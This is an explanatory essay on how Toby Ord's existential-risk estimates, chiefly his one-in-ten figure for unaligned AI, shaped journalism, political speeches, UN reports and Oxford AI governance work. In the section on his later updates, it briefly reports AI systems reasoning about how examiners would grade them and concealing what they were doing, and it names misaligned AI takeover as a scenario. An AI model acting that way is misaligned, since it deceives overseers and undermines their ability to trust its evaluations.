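# Toby Ord's influence on how AI is framed as an existential risk

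## The risk table, Russian roulette and "the precipice"

Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford University, first worked on global health and poverty. He founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities, and helped start effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. In March 2020 he published *The Precipice*, a book about the dangers that could permanently ruin humanity's future. Ord put the chance of such a disaster within the next hundred years at one in six. He thought the largest single risk came from artificial intelligence (AI) that humans cannot control, which he put at one in ten. Both numbers have since appeared in journalism, policy and career advice, so it matters exactly what Ord was estimating.

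### What counts as an existential catastrophe

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines existential risks as risks that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". An existential catastrophe is that destruction itself. Extinction is the plainest case, but Ord also includes a worldwide collapse of civilisation with no recovery and a dystopia that humanity could lock itself into with no way out. People would go on living in both, perhaps billions of them. All three outcomes are permanent, so a war that killed half the world would fall outside the definition if the survivors eventually rebuilt. Ord also says that new dark ages, terrible as they would be, are not his topic.

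So "one in six" is not the chance that everyone dies, though the mistake is easy to make, even for Ord's friends. In the week the book came out, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that Ord advises, published an interview by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. Its list of topics describes his AI figure as the chance of AI "causing human extinction".

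### The risk table

The numbers come from Table 6.1 of the book, which sets out Ord's personal estimates for the next 100 years.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
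| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| All natural risks (asteroids, supervolcanoes, exploding stars) | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** | **about 17%** |

"Anthropogenic" means human-caused, and "unaligned AI" means advanced AI whose goals conflict with human values and which humans cannot control. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, the forum writer MichaelA (2020) says the "other anthropogenic" row covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, aliens, microbes from other planets and the most radical scientific experiments.

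Only the natural risks have a long track record. *Homo sapiens* has survived about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction had been 1% in each one, the chance of surviving them all would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 2,000 times, or about two in a billion. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the record caps natural risk at under one in 2,000 per century, and his own figure is lower. He concedes that the argument works better for extinction than for collapse or dystopia. Engineered viruses and advanced AI have no such record, so their rows rest on argument and judgement. Evolution favours germs that spread, and killing the host helps only as far as it helps them spread, whereas a weapons programme or a murderous cult is trying to kill people. Ord thinks this difference in intent is why engineered pandemics are some 300 times as dangerous as natural ones.

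Anyone can check the total. If the rows are independent, the chance of escaping every catastrophe is the product of the chances of escaping each:

0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 × 0.997 ≈ 0.82

The last factor combines the small rows. The result is about an 18% chance of catastrophe, close enough to one in six given how coarsely Ord rounds. A reader who rejects the AI estimate but accepts the others still gets about 9%, or one in eleven, so AI accounts for roughly half the total. Removing both nuclear war and climate change would lower the total by less than a fifth of a percentage point.

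### How Ord got to one in ten

Ord split the AI figure into two estimates for Wiblin and colleagues. He put the chance that humanity builds something more intelligent than itself in the next 100 years at about 50%. If that happens, he gave humanity about an 80% chance of coming through the transition still in charge of its future, which leaves a 20% chance that it does not.

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Ord took the first factor from the overall view of AI researchers, which he reads in the book as roughly an even chance that AI agents able to outperform humans at almost every task will arrive in the coming century.

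The second factor, 20%, is Ord's own estimate. He argues for it by comparing humans with other animals. Humans, rather than blackbirds or orangutans, decide what happens on Earth because they have more intelligence, in a broad sense that includes communicating and working in teams. A machine with more of it would displace them. This is a reason to worry, but it does not explain why the figure should be 20% rather than 2% or 60%, and Ord granted in the book that the evidence on AI is far from watertight. If the second factor were 2%, the overall risk would be one in 100. Ord told a reader who put the risk at that level that they disagreed less than it seemed, because an existential risk of one in 100 would also be a key global priority.

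The row's scope is also somewhat unclear. Most of Ord's discussion concerns an AI system that seizes control for itself, the scenario that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made familiar in *Superintelligence* (2014). Later in the same chapter, Ord also mentions people gradually handing more power to AI systems and deliberately misusing very powerful ones. MichaelA could not tell whether the one in ten included these scenarios, excluded them as negligible, or left them uncounted. If Ord left them uncounted, his estimate for AI as a whole would be higher than one in ten.

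### Ord's caveats

Ord warned readers not to treat the numbers as precise or completely objective. He meant each to be the right order of magnitude, but said it "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". That puts AI between about 3% and 30%, and engineered pandemics between about 1% and 10%. Because those ranges overlap, the table only modestly supports ranking AI above pandemics. It supports ranking AI above the older dangers much more strongly, since the range for nuclear war reaches only 0.3%, a tenth of the lowest figure for AI. This assumes that a factor of three is wide enough, which MichaelA doubted.

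Ord's estimates, including the total of one in six, assume that humanity comes to recognize these risks and responds seriously. Without such a response, he thought the total would be about twice as high, or nearer one in three. Citing one in six as the chance of disaster if nobody acts therefore understates his estimate by about half.

### The revolver and the cliff edge

Early in the book, Ord likens the one-in-six figure to "Russian roulette", played with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver. The comparison is very quotable, and within weeks of the book's publication AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) had the odds in its headline.

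The comparison with Russian roulette shows well how risk accumulates with repetition. At one in six per century, humanity's chance of surviving four centuries is (5/6)⁴, or about 48%, and its chance of surviving ten is about 16%. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that a period this dangerous could last only a handful of centuries, because people will either reduce the risk or fall victim to it. In other respects, the revolver is a poor model. Ord's odds come from judgement rather than from counting chambers. He also thinks that human choices create nearly all of the risk and could remove most of it, whereas a player cannot change the odds of a given pull.

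Ord calls that dangerous period "the precipice", which he means as a label for an era, like the Enlightenment or the Renaissance. It began within the last century, when humanity gained the power to destroy itself, and it will end when people either acquire the wisdom to handle that power or fail to. His opening example of power without wisdom is from the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 27 October 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo while they were out of radio contact and American depth charges were exploding around them. The political officer consented, which would have been enough on any of the three other submarines in the group, but the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, was aboard this one and refused.

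Ord nevertheless calls *The Precipice* "not a pessimistic book", and in the introduction he describes the precipice as something humanity can "pull back from".

### What was already there

Much of this was old by 2020. Ord credits the astronomer Carl Sagan, who in the 1980s described humanity as growing powerful faster than it was growing wise and called the result a "Time of Perils". Bostrom defined existential risk in 2002 as the risk of an outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Ord's definition closely resembles Bostrom's, and he wrote *The Precipice* at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Oxford research centre that Bostrom founded.

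Others had also estimated the risk before Ord. In 2003 Martin Rees, the British Astronomer Royal, gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century. He was talking about a terrible setback to civilisation, which could stop well short of the permanent loss of potential covered by Ord's one in six. In 2008 FHI polled the participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19%. For extinction caused by superintelligent AI it was 5%, tied with weapons based on nanotechnology as the highest of the risks listed. Ord's overall estimate of about one in six was therefore not unusual among people who studied the subject, and neither was the prominence he gave to AI.

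Ord's table was new because it gave one person's estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe, over the same period, from risks ranging from exploding stars to AI. Readers could see at a glance that he rated AI a hundred times as dangerous as climate change. The FHI survey had covered extinction and disasters with smaller death tolls, but not existential catastrophe in Ord's wider sense, and it had no figures for several of the risks he included. MichaelA knew of no other single source with nearly as much coverage.

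### Ord's later updates

In February 2024 Ord returned to his estimates in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk at an effective altruism conference. He kept his figures for climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI because he had usually rounded to the nearest factor of ten and none had "moved that far". He thought climate risk had fallen because emissions were running well below the worst pathway and climate scientists now put the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 2.5–4°C, a narrower range than the earlier 1.5–4.5°C. He thought nuclear risk had risen, since Russia had invaded Ukraine and its last arms treaty with the United States was nearing its end. He saw many changes in the risks from pandemics and AI, but no clear overall direction.

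In the talk, Ord said that the book's main AI scenario "doesn't directly apply" to language models. That scenario, which he traced to Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, involves an agent, meaning a system that acts in pursuit of a goal and outmanoeuvres anyone who gets in its way. It suited the leading systems of the late 2010s, such as AlphaGo, which learned to play Go by trying to win. Language models, by contrast, learn by predicting human text. They are not inherently agents, and they take in a vast amount of human moral judgement from that text, so Ord thought the hard part was now getting machines to care about human values, rather than informing machines about them. He called the overall picture "mixed". He thought the new race between Microsoft and Google was bad, but he thought it was good that governments had started to take notice.

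Because the estimates are rounded, "mixed" could describe a fair amount of change. A rise from 10% to 20%, or a fall to 5%, would still be within the factor of three that Ord allowed for in 2020.

The point about agents was out of date by November 2025, when Ord said in the podcast interview *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025) that systems had become "more like agents again". Companies were now following training in text prediction with reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for succeeding at tasks. Some of these systems reasoned about how examiners would mark them and how to conceal what they were doing. In the book Ord had called AI the most speculative of the major risks. He now said that the case was "certainly less speculative" and that AI posed the most risk of any source at present, though he also thought that the able researchers who consider the danger overblown deserve respect.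 He gave no new probability, but he described four routes to disaster: takeover by a misaligned system, a human seizing power with AI's help, AI-assisted bioweapons, and a gradual loss of control as AI systems outcompete people for income. He did not know which was worst. Only the first clearly belongs in the 2020 table's row for unaligned AI.

In July 2026, in the 80,000 Hours conversation *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord again gave numbers, this time for when transformative AI might arrive. The term here means systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that at least double the pace of scientific progress. Wiblin reports Ord's median date as 2038. Ord put his 80% range at roughly three to 100 years, which leaves about a 10% chance that it takes more than a century.

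Updating the 2020 calculation with this gives 18%, but that figure should not be reported as Ord's estimate. The first factor would rise from 50% to around 90%, although the two definitions of the technology do not quite match. If the second factor stayed at 20%, the product would rise from 10% to 18%. But Ord has reasons to revise the second factor as well. He told 80,000 Hours that the gradual way in which AI now contributes to its own improvement looks "somewhat safer" than the sudden, fully automatic version that worried him some 15 years earlier, since people have more chances to watch and correct it. The one-in-100 chance of extinction that he mentioned in the same interview should not be reported as his estimate either. He used it to illustrate the scale of the risk, since even at those odds the expected toll is 80 million lives, more than were lost in the Second World War.

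## Quotation in journalism, speeches and official reports

*The Precipice* came out as Covid-19 was taking hold in Britain and the United States, and the first part of it to reach a large audience was about disease. On 6 March 2020 the Guardian ran an edited extract, Ord's *Why we need worst-case thinking to prevent pandemics* (2020). The Future of Humanity Institute summarised its subject as Covid-19, earlier pandemics and the existential risk from biotechnology. Wiblin and colleagues noted that it was the most read article on the Guardian's US site on the book's launch day, and another news site reprinted it as Ord's *To understand pandemics, it is important to consider history's worst-case scenarios*. These readers encountered Ord's worst-case thinking about disease rather than AI.

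AI featured more in the reviews and profiles. Chivers (2020) reviewed the book for the Spectator in *How close is humanity to destroying itself?* The magazine's summary under the headline paired AI with a killer virus and described humanity as "moving towards the precipice". Chivers himself opened with a nuclear near miss from one of the book's appendices, in which an American captain on Okinawa refused orders to launch during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Chivers had already written a book on a similar topic, so his review is poor evidence that Ord persuaded him.

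Later that year, Corinne Purtill wrote in her New Yorker profile, *How close is humanity to the edge* (2020), that Ord gives unaligned AI a one-in-ten chance "of ending humanity" within a hundred years. That is close to what Ord claimed, but his estimate also includes futures in which people survive and have lost control of what happens to them.

Oxford's alumni website used the roulette comparison in a headline. The article, *We're all playing Russian roulette* (Lofthouse, 2020), reported Ord's overall estimate of one in six, his estimate of one in ten for AI, and his explanation of "the precipice". Lofthouse also noted that Martin Rees had used Russian roulette in 2003, in *Our Final Century*, and had called the gamble "blazingly foolish".

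The metaphor by itself is weak evidence of Ord's influence. A politician who likens this century to Russian roulette could have taken the comparison from Rees, or from no particular source. "Precipice" is weaker evidence still, because it is an ordinary English word for the edge of a disaster. "One in six this century" is much more distinctive, and a quotation attributed to Ord establishes where the words came from. But even an attributed quotation proves only that the speaker or speechwriter had come across Ord, not that anyone made a different decision as a result.

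### Boris Johnson and the British government

In *PM speech at the UN General Assembly*, Johnson (2021) told world leaders on 22 September that humanity had reached a dangerous age. "In the words of the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord", he said, "we are just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble". This is the most prominent quotation of Ord by a politician, but it has almost nothing to do with AI.

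Johnson seems to have taken more from Ord than the line he credited. He began with the fossil record, which suggests that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. Humanity has existed for about 200,000 years, so if the million years were scaled down to a human life of 80, humanity would now be 16. Ord had made much the same comparison to Lofthouse in April 2020, also using the fossil record and putting humanity at 16, and had added that humanity was "risking the whole of our future for the next ten minutes".

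Johnson used all this to argue for action at COP26, the climate summit Britain was about to host in Glasgow. He asked for commitments on coal, cars, cash and trees. He mentioned AI once, as one of the things green start-ups were using to improve food production. Ord rates climate change far below AI as an existential risk, and he had told Lofthouse that warming could kill or displace millions without bringing total collapse. Johnson did not misquote him, since the comparison of humanity to an adolescent is about its power growing faster than its wisdom, which fits climate change well enough. But the speech is not evidence that Ord had changed how Johnson thought about AI.

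Ord also made a case to the British government directly. *Future Proof*, a policy report on which he is the first of eleven named authors, called for a transformation of the UK's resilience to extreme risks. The second author, Angus Mercer, runs the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a non-profit that puts policymakers in touch with academics, and had worked as a policy adviser and speechwriter at the Department for International Development. The report is a more promising route into government than a line in a speech, but if ministers adopted one of its recommendations, it would be hard to say how much of the credit belonged to Ord rather than to his ten co-authors.

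### The United Nations

The United Nations Development Programme gave Ord six pages in its 2020 *Human Development Report*. *Existential risks to humanity* (Ord, 2020) brought the concept, by name, into a flagship UN publication. The report's theme was the Anthropocene, the idea that human activity has become a dominant force shaping the planet, and its summary is about planetary pressures, inequality and Covid-19. As with Johnson, the broader subject of existential risk came up in an environmental context.

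Ord had a more direct part in *Our Common Agenda*, which António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, published on 10 September 2021, twelve days before Johnson spoke. The UN had asked Ord to contribute as an outside expert. finm and ab (2021), in *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, record two of the points he pressed:

- "Future generations" should not just mean young people.
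- International institutions should start to deal with risks worse than Covid-19, up to and including existential ones.

The published report matches specific advice that Ord gave. Guterres distinguished today's young people from future generations, and wrote that institutions should be ready for "potentially more extreme, or even existential, threats". This match is better evidence of influence than a quotation, but it isn't proof, because Guterres drew on many consultations and other people could have made the same points. A draft from before Ord's contribution would help to settle whether he influenced the report.

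finm and ab also hear *The Precipice* in a sentence where Guterres says that humanity acquired the power to cause its own extinction at the dawn of the nuclear age. They may be right. But Carl Sagan and Jonathan Schell were writing about this in the early 1980s, and finm and ab themselves cite a UNESCO declaration of 1997 which warned that "the very existence of humankind" was under threat.

Guterres mostly proposed ways to plan for the future. He wanted a Futures Lab to assess the long-term effects of policies, a Special Envoy for Future Generations, a report on global risks every five years, and an Emergency Platform that would bring leaders together in a major crisis. Ord wrote on Twitter that he had never imagined seeing so many such proposals in one UN report. The member states would decide whether to adopt them.

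Very little of it concerned AI. Guterres's examples of extreme risks were a biological attack, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, a nuclear event, a fast-moving environmental disaster, and scientific or technological developments "gone awry". AI could fall under the last of these, but he named it only elsewhere, as a long-term challenge alongside gene editing and in a proposal to regulate AI so that it is "aligned with shared global values". He also suggested limits on lethal autonomous weapons. finm and ab were pleased to see the word "aligned", a technical term in AI safety, though they conceded that it might be a coincidence. They were less pleased that Guterres had called large-scale disinformation an existential risk, so if the UN took that term from Ord, it did not keep all of his meaning.

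### Andrew Leigh and the slide to "extinction"

Andrew Leigh, an economist and Labor member of the Australian parliament, has used Ord's numbers for longer than any other politician discussed here. He quoted them in his 2021 book *What's the Worst That Could Happen?* and again in an article about it, the Lowy Institute's *What's the worst that could happen?*. In the article, Leigh gives Ord's one in six as the chance of a "species-ending event" in the next century and compares this to playing Russian roulette once a century. He adds that if this continues for a millennium, there is a five in six chance that humans never reach the year 3000. His arithmetic is right, since the risk over ten such centuries is about 84%.

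The article lists machines smarter than people as one of several dangers, along with nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change. Leigh's own theme was populism, which he thought made all of them worse.

By 2026 Leigh was an assistant minister, and AI had become half of his subject. On 21 May he gave a lecture on the economics of human extinction, the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026). He said extinction means "the complete loss of our species. No survivors, no recovery, no second act." Two sentences later, he said that Ord puts the odds of "such a catastrophe" at one in six.

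Ord's one in six covers more than extinction. It also includes an unrecoverable collapse and an inescapable dystopia, both of which would leave survivors. Other scholars also distinguish existential risk from extinction, as ÓhÉigeartaigh does in *Extinction of the human species* (2025). Ord's table does not give a separate figure for extinction. If, for illustration, extinction made up half of the one in six, the chance of it happening this century would be one in twelve, and Leigh's figure for the chance of humanity dying out within a millennium would drop from 84% to about 58%.

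The difference also matters to Leigh's economics. He measures the value of the future with a standard welfare formula:

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt

u(c_t) is how well off people are at time t, and ρ is the rate at which the formula discounts the future. S_t is 1 while humanity exists and 0 after extinction, so the formula gives no value to anything after extinction. E is the average over possible futures. In a permanent dystopia, S_t stays at 1 and u(c_t) is low forever. If life there were bad enough for u(c_t) to be negative, the formula would rank the dystopia below extinction. Treating the whole one-in-six risk as the chance that S_t becomes 0 therefore overstates the risk of extinction and leaves out the risk of permanent dystopia.

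Leigh partly corrects this as he goes on. He allows that a catastrophe ruling out recovery "could also belong" with extinction, and later in the lecture he correctly gives Ord's 17% as the chance of an existential catastrophe. He also thanks Ord for comments on earlier drafts, so the two were in contact, but this doesn't establish whether Ord saw the sentence about "no survivors" or let it pass.

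Many others have also replaced "existential catastrophe" with "extinction". *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* has "extinction" in its headline but opens by quoting Ord's phrase "existential catastrophe". Ord's own wording has not always been clear. He told Lofthouse that there was "a very appreciable chance that this is the end", which most people would take to mean that everyone dies.

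The newswire coverage kept the simple version of Ord's estimate. In *Fears rogue AI could lead to ultimate demise of humans*, de Silva reported that Leigh would define extinction as the complete loss of the species and cite Ord's one-in-six estimate of its likelihood. This is the clearest example of Ord's figure still appearing in the news in 2026, and it appeared because a minister repeated it.

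Ord's table shaped Leigh's lecture. Leigh took its estimates of 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics, calculated that together they made up around three-quarters of the total risk, and chose those two as his case studies. His argument for spending money on them relied instead on the economist Charles Jones, whose model in some versions justifies spending 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even if future generations count for nothing. He took the probability of an AI disaster from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median answer was 5% or 10% depending on the wording. Leigh's conclusion would still hold if Ord's 10% estimate for AI were several times too high.

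Quoting Ord does not necessarily mean supporting stricter rules on AI. Leigh had been quoting Ord since 2021 and had repeated his numbers in public. But De Silva reported that the Australian government had planned mandatory guardrails for AI and then backed away from them, and that Leigh was among the senior Labor figures who favoured a light touch. Perhaps he thought that existing laws were enough, or that such guardrails would do little about the extreme risks.

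### What moved governments in 2023

Ord gives his own book hardly any role in his account of how governments came to take AI risk seriously. *The Precipice Revisited* starts with October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced computer chips to China. ChatGPT came out a month later, followed by Microsoft's Bing chatbot and GPT-4 in early 2023, and the public could see how far AI had come. In May, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning, said they were deeply worried about what they had helped to create.

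Later that month they joined many other prominent people in AI in signing a one-sentence statement that called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* quotes the statement. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, issued a similar warning. By the end of November President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, and 28 countries and the European Union had signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. Ord called the whole change "an amazing shift" in 16 months.

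The dates support him. Johnson's speech, *Our Common Agenda* and Leigh's article on his book all drew on Ord's work or advice, but together they contained little about AI. Governments acted on AI after people had used ChatGPT and the field's best-known scientists had spoken up. The wording of the 2023 statement isn't much like Ord's either. It uses "extinction" rather than "existential catastrophe", gives no probability, and places AI beside nuclear war, which Ord rates in his table as a hundred times less dangerous.

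*The Precipice* could still have influenced officials more slowly, in ways that quotations would not show. An official who read it in 2020, for example, might have found Hinton's warning easier to believe in 2023. Ord also took part in these events, and his talk to an effective altruism conference gave a chronology rather than a test of causes. His account is therefore good evidence about the timing but much weaker evidence that his book mattered little.

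Near the end of the talk, Ord said that one British prime minister had quoted *The Precipice* at the UN and another had held a major summit on existential risk from AI. Both statements are true, but together they could lead a listener to think that Johnson had given an early warning about AI, when he had been talking about climate change.

### The numbers people quote now

When the risk of extinction from AI became a big news story in the autumn of 2026, the coverage quoted estimates from people other than Ord. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) describes the term, short for "probability of doom", as "suddenly mainstream" and traces the latest burst of attention to a tweet by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists that tweet with earlier warnings from Hinton, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.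 A year earlier, *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) had opened a round-up of Australian expert opinion with Hinton's estimate.

Some of the newer figures are far higher than Ord's. Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, wrote in TIME that there is about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of AI, though he said he was not claiming precision (Irving 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, warned even more urgently in a lecture covered by Wilkins (2026) in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*. Both men compared the odds to a coin flip, though Christiano was describing a world that builds AI as fast as it can.

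| Who | Estimate | Of what | Over what period | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years from 2020 | *The Precipice* |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | No end date; the next 2–10 years decide it | Irving |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Harford |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction from AI | 30 years | Snoswell and colleagues |
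| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | No date | Axios |
| Paul Christiano | Maybe 20% | Misaligned AI ends normal life, through death, enslavement or collateral damage | 1 year | Wilkins |
| AI forecasting systems | Under 5% | AI kills roughly a billion people | By 2050 | Harford |

These estimates cover different periods and outcomes, so ranking them by percentage would be a mistake. Ord's 10% is for the whole century, which would be about 1% a decade if spread evenly. Hubinger gives more than 10% for a single decade, and for a narrower outcome, since he counts only the death of every human. Ord's figure startled many readers in 2020, but it is cautious compared with what some people in the AI industry now say in public.

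Estimates of the risk from AI vary more widely than Ord's table suggests. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports estimates as high as 99.99%, from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, and quotes Hinton saying that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, whereas Ord's table rates AI as the greater risk.

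Newcomers to the subject may also start from a book other than Ord's. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who had worried mainly about climate change, explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) how he came to take the question more seriously. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who had left research for AI safety, asked him to join an advisory panel. Another mathematician gave him *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which he finished within a day. Gowers remarks that in some circles a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years is "not an extreme position". He is only one reader, but unlike most people who quote a probability, he says what changed his mind.

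Harford doubts that trading these numbers is a good way to start a serious conversation, and he complains that AI is distracting people from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. That complaint applies more to a lone P(doom) estimate than to Ord's table, which also includes estimates for the other three risks.

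## Oxford institutions, funding and careers

Most politicians and journalists who cite Ord know him through his book. People in AI governance, the study of how governments, companies and international bodies should manage advanced AI, may also know him as a colleague. His influence on colleagues is harder to trace, because comments on drafts and remarks at board meetings rarely leave a public record.

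### From FHI to the AI Governance Initiative

Bostrom started the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 with a small part of a gift from the philanthropist James Martin. The gift totalled over £70 million, the largest in Oxford's history at the time, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Ord was writing papers with Bostrom by 2006, and he was a research fellow at FHI until it closed on 16 April 2024. According to FHI, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020, the year *The Precipice* came out, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The freeze meant that FHI could not hire people the book had persuaded.

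Ord is now a senior researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI). He also sits on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began within FHI. He has advised the UN, the World Health Organization, the OECD and the UK Prime Minister's Office, according to AIGI's *Dr Toby Ord*. Forethought, a research group where he is an affiliate, also lists Google DeepMind in its profile, *Toby Ord*. Neither source gives dates or subjects for this advice. Given his background in global health, his advice to the World Health Organization, for example, may have had nothing to do with AI.

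AI became a major subject at FHI mainly through Bostrom. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, gives an insider's account that he admits is neither complete nor unbiased. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence* (2014). While he was writing it, FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI, in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind gave a talk. FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. In 2020 Ord published the general book on existential risk that Bostrom had set out to write. By then, AI had been one of FHI's signature topics for years.

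The political scientist Allan Dafoe did more than Ord to turn this interest into a field of governance research. He wrote *AI governance: a research agenda* (2018) at FHI and founded GovAI, which says its work began in 2016. Robert Trager, another political scientist, has led AIGI, where Ord is a researcher.

FHI's list of its key papers, a rough guide to who did what, includes eight on AI safety and nine on AI governance. Ord wrote one of these 17, *Lessons from the development of the atomic bomb* (2022). His other papers on the list are mostly about existential risk, ethics and the very long-term future. Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman wrote the oldest of the governance papers, *Racing to the precipice*, in 2013, so even the word "precipice" was in use at FHI seven years before Ord's book *The Precipice*. Ord may also have shaped some of his colleagues' work through conversations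 and advice, which the list doesn't record. Still, he does not seem to have been a founder of Oxford's AI governance research in the way Bostrom and Dafoe were.

GovAI has probably had influence independently of Ord. Its 2024 annual report lists the first authoritative international report on AI risks and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the projects that drew on its researchers. In 2026, GovAI reported that people from its training programmes had gone on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute in 2025. GovAI's researchers did the work, though Ord shares responsibility for the organisation as a board member.

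### Ord's essays on AI governance

Since 2025 Ord has written much more directly about AI. Forethought lists five of his essays from that year, most of them about how AI systems improve and what the improvement costs. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, from 13 February 2025, is the most relevant to policy.

Companies use computing power both to build a model, which is called training, and to run it each time somebody uses it, which is called inference. Ord explained the difference to 80,000 Hours by comparing the model to an employee. More training is like sending the employee to university for longer, while more inference is like giving them 1,000 minutes instead of ten to write a report, with time for second drafts.

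Until about 2024 companies had relied mostly on more training. Ord thinks this was always a poor bargain. By his reckoning, halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much computing power. If error falls as a power of computing power C, then

error ∝ C^(−a), with (10⁶)^a = 2, so a ≈ 0.05

Because the exponent is so small, a tenfold increase in computing power removes only about 11% of the error. Reports in late 2024 suggested that OpenAI was disappointed with a model trained with ten times as much computing power as GPT-4, and companies turned towards inference.

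A company pays for most of a model's training once, but it pays for inference every time the model is used. Ord's rule of thumb is that replacing a tenfold increase in training with inference makes each use ten times as expensive. Suppose that AI would transform the world at what people once imagined as "GPT-6 level", two steps beyond GPT-4. Each earlier step had taken roughly 100 times more computing power, so two steps would take roughly 10,000 times more. If all of that increase came from inference, work that might have cost $1 an hour would cost $10,000 an hour, and few employers would replace workers with AI at that price.

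This creates a problem for rules based on training compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The presumption wouldn't apply to a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, even if its owner ran it with 100 times the usual inference. On Ord's rule of thumb, that model could then perform like one trained with 10²⁶, ten times the threshold. Regulators can designate a model on other grounds, but they would have to notice it first.

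Access to AI also becomes less equal. Ord quoted Andy Warhol's remark that the president and the bum on the corner drink the same Coke. For a while AI was a bit like that, because almost anyone could afford the best model. Ord thinks "that era is over", and pointed to a new OpenAI subscription that cost ten times as much as the old one.

It would also be good news if the first human-level systems were very expensive to run, because they would spread gradually as costs fell, and researchers could study them for years before they were everywhere. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, added that the world might not have enough computing power to run all the copies that a system trying to take over would need. Ord agreed but did not expect the high costs to last.

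The argument depends on companies getting their gains from inference instead of training, and Ord acknowledged that people dispute how far training had stalled. The argument is also weaker if companies use the extra inference internally to produce training data for the next model. They then pay for the improvement once and sell it cheaply, and a regulator could still catch it by counting that computation as training.

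The essay addresses rules that regulators use, so it could affect policy more directly than the risk table could. Good evidence that it had changed policy would be a regulator's document that cites it, or at least one that adopts its reasoning soon afterwards. Reasoning models had made the shift to inference obvious to many people by early 2025, so others could have drawn the same conclusion as Ord.

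### Moratoria and moral norms

Ord has also been looking at how scientists have held back from dangerous research. He discussed some "unpublished thoughts" on scientific moratoria in a podcast with Forethought, and discussed the case for a moratorium on superintelligence with Wiblin in July 2026. He prefers the word "moratorium" to "pause" because development resumes by default after a pause, whereas under a moratorium somebody has to make the case for lifting the ban.

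A common objection is that the United States and China could never verify such an agreement. Ord replied that during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union reduced the number of bombers that could reach each other's territory by sawing planes in half and leaving the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. He suggested that countries could destroy AI chips in matching numbers, and also mentioned inspections and chips that report their own location. He was particularly impatient with people who had thought about verification for less than a day and concluded that it was impossible.

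He granted that a moratorium could backfire. It might provoke a backlash, and developers could accumulate computing power and work just below the limit, ready to race when the ban ended. But a long ban could also come to seem normal and deter speculative investors, and governments could also restrict chipmaking equipment.

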